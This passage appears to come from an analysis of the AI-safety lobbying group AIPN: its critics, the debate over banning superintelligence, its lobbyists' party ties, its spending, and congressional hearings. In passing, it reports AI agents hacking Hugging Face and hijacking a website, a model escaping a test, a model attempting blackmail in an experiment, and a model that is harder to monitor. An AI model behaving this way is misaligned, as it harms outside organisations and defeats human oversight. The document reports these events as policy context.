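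Critics on the left add that alarm about the future can be convenient for AI companies. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) argues that existing laws would be a better response than panic. It suggests that the real reason for talk of a slowdown might be the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are spending investors' money very quickly. Such a motive would be a good reason not to rely on the companies' word, though their warnings could still be true.

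The two concerns compete only if attention in Congress is so scarce that a hearing or bill on one takes the place of one on the other. In that case, the choice depends largely on how likely loss of control is and how soon it could happen. The appeal's case was that very few groups talk directly to lawmakers about AGI, so AIPN's work would be hard to replace. Starr did not argue that present harms are unimportant, and AIPN has not ignored them entirely. Its 2026 filing includes a bill on AI's effects on jobs, and at the 2025 hearing Beall worried about people becoming "unemployable" and called for more discussion of it.

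By late 2026 the division had narrowed. Public Citizen itself called AI "potentially extinction-inducing" and signed the September letter alongside Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and several AI safety groups. The letter described catastrophic risks as substantial and also mentioned the safety of children who use chatbots.

Incidents with AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, help explain the change. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and others that turned a German website into a message board for themselves. The agents harmed outside organisations in ways OpenAI had not intended. These incidents make loss of control less speculative, which helps AIPN's case, but they fall well short of the lasting loss of control that AIPN fears most.

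### Should the government ban superintelligence?

Others think AIPN asks for too little. ControlAI, a campaign group that has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, wants a global prohibition on developing superintelligence. It argues that if superintelligence could cause human extinction and nobody knows how to control it, the only safe policy is for nobody to build it. Tests, audits and whistleblower laws may show how close companies are to building it, but would not necessarily stop them. ControlAI therefore does not support policies that leave the extinction risk in place, and cites a moratorium on data centres as one such policy.

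In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill of this kind, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call reported that the ban would also cover systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive people, change their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. The first two signs are broad enough that a strict reading might cover some systems already in use.

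AIPN does not appear to have taken a public position on a ban. Beall accepts much of the reasoning behind one. Beall said in the FAR.AI talk that nobody yet knows how to build advanced systems that people can reliably steer, and has also said that no army could defeat an escaped superintelligence. ControlAI starts from similar premises and concludes that governments must forbid the technology, while Beall would test it, restrict China's access to chips and seek an agreement with Beijing. They disagree partly about whether researchers could learn to control such systems in time, and partly about whether governments could enforce a worldwide ban.

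Automated AI research is the closest thing to a stopping point in Beall's public statements. At the hearing, Beall called it a "very clear red line" when an AGI-level system could build its own successors, but proposed government testing and more technical expertise in government rather than a prohibition. The subject has since gained wider attention. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the potential threat from automated AI research serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

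The United States is unlikely to support a global ban for now. Trump told the United Nations in September that the country opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Some safety advocates are doubtful too. Brendan Steinhauser, who co-founded Beall's super PAC, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

The evidence on control is less favorable to AIPN. Irwin reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, was more capable than the company's earlier models and harder to monitor. AIPN's approach depends on testers being able to tell what a model is doing. If later models are even harder to monitor, AIPN will have more difficulty answering ControlAI's objection to relying on tests.

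## Does the record support the claim to be bipartisan?

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and neither party usually has that many. A group that wants new AI laws therefore needs supporters in both parties, and AIPN tells donors that it has them. Its claim to be bipartisan could mean that it belongs to neither party, that it has access to both, or that it has changed minds in both. Public evidence supports AIPN's independence fairly well and its access in part, but there is very little evidence of its influence.

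### The lobbyists' parties

AIPN calls itself nonpartisan in the lobbying register, and there is no public sign that it has endorsed a candidate. Its tax status doesn't prove that it is nonpartisan, because a social welfare group may do some election work as long as this is not its main activity. The people who lobby for it are better evidence.

When Skyline Capitol registered to lobby for AIPN in April 2025, it named three lobbyists, all of whom had worked for Republicans. AIPN's own *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter of 2026 lists seven people. The table gives the party each one served and each name's first appearance in that registration or AIPN's two reports for 2026.

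| Lobbyist | Party served | Earlier posts include | Earliest appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Stewart | Republican | Representative from Utah, 2013–2023 | April 2025 |
| Clay White | Republican | Chief of staff to Stewart; aide to Rep. Jason Chaffetz | April 2025 |
| Liam Anderson | Republican | Communications director to Stewart and Rep. Mike Garcia | April 2025 |
| Shaun Taylor | Republican | Deputy chief of staff to Rep. Pat Fallon | First quarter of 2026 |
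| Anderson "Drew" Ferguson | Republican | Representative from Georgia, 2017–2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Ethan Saxon | Democratic | Deputy chief of staff to Sen. Richard Blumenthal; chief of staff to Rep. Mikie Sherrill | First quarter of 2026 |
| Carrie Adams | Democratic | Communications director to Sen. John Fetterman; digital director to Speaker Nancy Pelosi | First quarter of 2026 |

Taylor, Saxon and Adams may have started earlier, because the comparison leaves out AIPN's own reports for 2025.

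The list of five Republicans and two Democrats clearly tilts Republican. But Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress in this period, so any lobbying group had a practical reason to favour them. The two Democrats, Saxon and Adams, are experienced and have senior contacts, and a group that wanted only Republican votes would have had little use for them. AIPN lists all seven people under each of its four subject areas, so there is no sign that the Democrats handle separate issues. The form does not show how much work each person did.

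Stewart has the strongest party ties. In October 2025 he became chair of a new AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump (*AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team*, 2025). Stewart said the team took inspiration from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The institute introduced him as an expert on AI and national security but did not mention that he was lobbying for AIPN, which readers of the team's recommendations would have good reason to want to know. He was still lobbying for AIPN in 2026.

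Stewart has also worked with a Democrat, the former Oklahoma representative Brad Carson. Together they formed two super PACs to elect candidates who favour AI guardrails, according to Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. The super PACs belong to a network around the nonprofit Public First Action, which had raised $80 million by the end of June. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes one committee in the network that supports Republicans, one that supports Democrats and one that is bipartisan. There is no public evidence that any of this money reaches AIPN.

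### What AIPN spends on lobbying

Figures from Legis1 imply that AIPN declared $140,000 of lobbying expenses in the second quarter of 2025, its first as a registered lobbying group, and $124,000 in the third. Skyline's fees, which should be included in these amounts, made up about a third of them. Congress.wiki's later total for Skyline is $130,000, which implies about $45,000 more in fees for the last quarter.

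All of that $130,000 went to a firm whose lobbyists for AIPN were Republicans. It's unclear what AIPN paid for Democratic help, since neither Saxon's employer nor Adams's appears on the forms.

The Vogel Group's fee for advising AIPN is not public either. Vogel's other clients include the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Bloomberg Government. This is awkward for AIPN because it lobbies on the Chip Security Act and several other bills to keep advanced chips, which Nvidia sells, out of China. At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said Nvidia had claimed that export controls would stunt its growth. Large lobbying firms often have clients whose interests conflict, and there is no evidence that Vogel has held back in its work for AIPN, but a donor might reasonably ask how the firm handles this conflict.

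These sums are small by industry standards. Anthropic alone spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That is about 14 times what AIPN declared for the second quarter of 2025.

### Private dinners and public meetings

The main evidence for AIPN's access is its own account. Starr did not name the guests at its private dinners and other events, but told donors that about half of its "engagements" had been with each party. It is unclear whether an engagement means a dinner, a meeting with a member's staff or something briefer, so the dinners could have been split unevenly. Lobbying reports can't resolve this, because AIPN has to name only the chambers and agencies it contacted, not individual members.

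The only outside evidence that Beall briefed the House Democratic Caucus is Representative Ted Lieu's repost. It is good evidence because Lieu, as the caucus's vice chair, would have known if the briefing had not happened.

Better confirmation comes from April 2026, when Beall spoke at a quiet gathering of lawmakers, experts and industry leaders. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race meant "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". According to SecurityWeek, Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge on AI. The Office of Rep. Min, a California Democrat, republished the story. This shows that AIPN attended a meeting with members who take the subject seriously, but not that it arranged the meeting or prompted Crane's question.

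AIPN can therefore reach some members of both parties, but Starr is the only source for the claim that its contacts are split evenly between the two.

### How members questioned Beall

The hearing of 25 June 2025 is the best public record of how each party responds to AIPN's case. Beall told the House Select Committee on the CCP that the race to superintelligence endangers everyone, whoever wins. Five Republicans and two Democrats then questioned him, and a third Democrat, Ro Khanna, invited the whole panel to answer a question.

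Most of the Republicans asked about competition with China. The chairman, John Moolenaar, asked how important it was to stop chip smuggling, and Darin LaHood asked whether differing state laws would slow the country down. Dusty Johnson asked about the risk of putting data centres abroad. Beall thought doing so was probably good in the near term, because the United States was short of energy, but said that much depended on who controlled the chips. Ashley Hinson asked about espionage. Beall thanked her for saying "weaponize" instead of "misuse" and called the Chinese model DeepSeek "our Sputnik moment".

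Nathaniel Moran of Texas came closest to AIPN's main concern. He said AI systems would soon be able to do their own research, sometimes in ways people could not control, and asked Beall what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall named systems that can build their own successors, and Moran replied, "I absolutely agree". But Moran had raised automated research before Beall answered, and he ended by repeating that America had to win the race.

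The Democrats' questions were more varied. Seth Moulton wanted an international agreement, like the Geneva Conventions, to limit extreme uses of AI. Beall said the United States needed to know what it wanted in three areas: the effect of AI on the balance between nuclear powers, weapons that kill without human control, and superintelligence. Moulton's time ran out before Beall could say what an agreement on superintelligence should contain.

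Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, and whether that could create an independent AI that every country would have to deal with. Her question was the closest to AIPN's mission, but she had also run out of time and asked for written answers. Khanna asked about jobs, and Beall replied that industry's talk of universal basic income and a digital utopia led to "the gulag".

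Some of the strongest exchanges did not involve Beall. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Anthropic's Jack Clark about a test in which the company's model had tried to blackmail an engineer. After Clark tried to reassure him, Dunn said, "I am not sure I feel a lot better". Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, and called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project, less than an hour after hearing Beall argue nearly the opposite.

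Members of both parties expressed concern about losing control and enthusiasm for the race that morning. This is encouraging for AIPN, because neither party has made AGI its own issue, but it shows what members already thought more than what they learned from Beall. Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, announced a bill on AGI safety in his opening remarks, before Beall had spoken.

Outside observers also noticed a change. Lawmakers showed "a level of situational awareness that would have been unthinkable just months ago", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought most of the talk was rhetoric about beating China, though he praised some excellent questions and Beall's answer on jobs. He also quoted Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI Congress had ever held. Wildeford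 is now head of policy at AIPI, so his praise is not independent evidence for Colson's organisations.

### The claim about 30 members

The charity AIPI, rather than AIPN, makes the boldest claim of influence. In its appeal on Manifund, AIPI wrote that very few people in Congress were discussing AGI, superintelligence or loss of control at the start of 2025, but that over 30 members from both parties had since publicly engaged with these subjects without dismissing them. AIPI claimed "substantial credit for a sizable portion of this shift" and called Beall's testimony an inflection point.

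The count is plausible, but AIPI did not name the members, give their parties or say how many had spoken about the subject before 2025. Thirty members is less than 6% of Congress, and engaging with an idea is an easy standard to meet. Torres would presumably meet it, although he wants to win the race that Beall says nobody can win.

Credit is harder to assign, because so much else was pushing Congress in the same direction:

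- DeepSeek's release in January 2025 alarmed both parties about Chinese AI.
- Anthropic published the blackmail experiment that Dunn and others brought up at the hearing, and Clark told the committee that extremely powerful systems could arrive by late 2026.
- ControlAI was also briefing members and their staff.
- Lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI work in the first quarter of 2026, 36% more than a year earlier, according to Oprysko (2026). More than 100 organisations hired AI lobbyists for the first time.

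Oprysko also quoted the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman, who said no issue in over two decades had drawn more interest from both parties. Members would probably have started talking about AGI without AIPN, though perhaps later or less seriously.

These causes are hard to separate in the case of Moran and Lieu. In July 2026 the two introduced a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI models, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Quartz (2026) reported that Lieu cited the incident directly, and the simplest explanation is that it prompted the bill. Beall had also answered Moran's questions and briefed Lieu's caucus, so AIPN could present the bill as the result of patient work with both parties. That work may have helped to make the two men receptive, but neither is known to have said so.

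Better evidence would start with a dated list of the 30 members and what each had said about AGI before and after meeting AIPN. Even this could mislead, because members who accept an invitation to a dinner about superintelligence are probably more interested in it than most. A fairer test would compare them with similar members who never met the group. Statements from members or their staff that AIPN had changed their minds would also help, as would drafts showing that a bill used AIPN's wording. AIPN may well have some of this material, but it has not published it.

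### Is it bipartisanship or salesmanship?

A sceptic could look at the same record and say that AIPN is bipartisan only in the sense that it buys access to both parties. On this view, donors whom the public mostly can't identify pay former members of Congress and their aides to lobby their old colleagues, and each party hears the version of the argument that it will like best.

Some conservatives already suspect AI safety groups of something similar. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that two other groups had spent nearly $50,000 in Nebraska to promote a Republican's bill on AI safety plans. At the June hearing, Hinson asked Clark about colleagues at Anthropic who had come from the Biden administration and from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Neither example is evidence about AIPN, but because most of its donors are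 anonymous, AIPN couldn't easily disprove such a suspicion about itself.

The charge that AIPN tailors its message has some support. In his spoken testimony to a committee hostile to China, Beall left out his call for a treaty with China and spoke of American "dominance". Other evidence suggests that he doesn't simply flatter his audience. He warned Khanna, a progressive, that basic income leads to the gulag, an argument unlikely to appeal to him. Skyline's Republicans registered to lobby on "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", and AIPN's 2026 reports describe the work of its Democrats in the same words, though lobbyists may speak differently in private.

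AIPN could fairly reply that it has little choice but to pay for access. Its staff had almost no experience in Congress, members have little time, and AI companies hire well-connected lobbyists. If a small group refused to do the same, the companies' arguments would go unanswered. Choosing words that a listener will understand is also a normal part of persuasion, as long as the proposals stay the same. These are reasonable grounds for hiring lobbyists from both parties, but not for keeping donors secret. AIPN could name the donors who agreed to it and still get its meetings with members.

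### The risk of polarisation

In the 2025 appeal, Starr listed "rapid partisan polarization that freezes our bipartisan strategy" among the most likely causes of failure. If AI safety became one party's cause, the other would have a reason to oppose it, and AIPN's contacts in that other party would be much less useful.

There were signs of a partisan divide over AI in 2026. In July, Lieu said he could not name "a single law passed this term by House Republican leadership" with any guardrails on AI, according to his office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026). In August, after a series of hacking incidents, Common Dreams reported that Greg Casar and nearly 20 other Democrats had called for the heads of the leading AI companies to testify under oath; no Republican joined them.

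Yet the most important bills had sponsors from both parties, and some of the sharpest disputes were within one party. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would make leading developers disclose the risks of new models and would temporarily override state AI laws. Legis1 reported that Lieu, also a Democrat, said the draft "is not something that would work" and criticised the pair for not building consensus first.

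AIPN's strategy is therefore under strain but has not stalled. A harder problem may be that agreement between the parties has produced so few laws. Lieu was still trying to pass the kill-switch bill in November, in the last weeks of the session, according to his office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then, critics had called such proposals political theatre and warned that some would be technically difficult to carry out.
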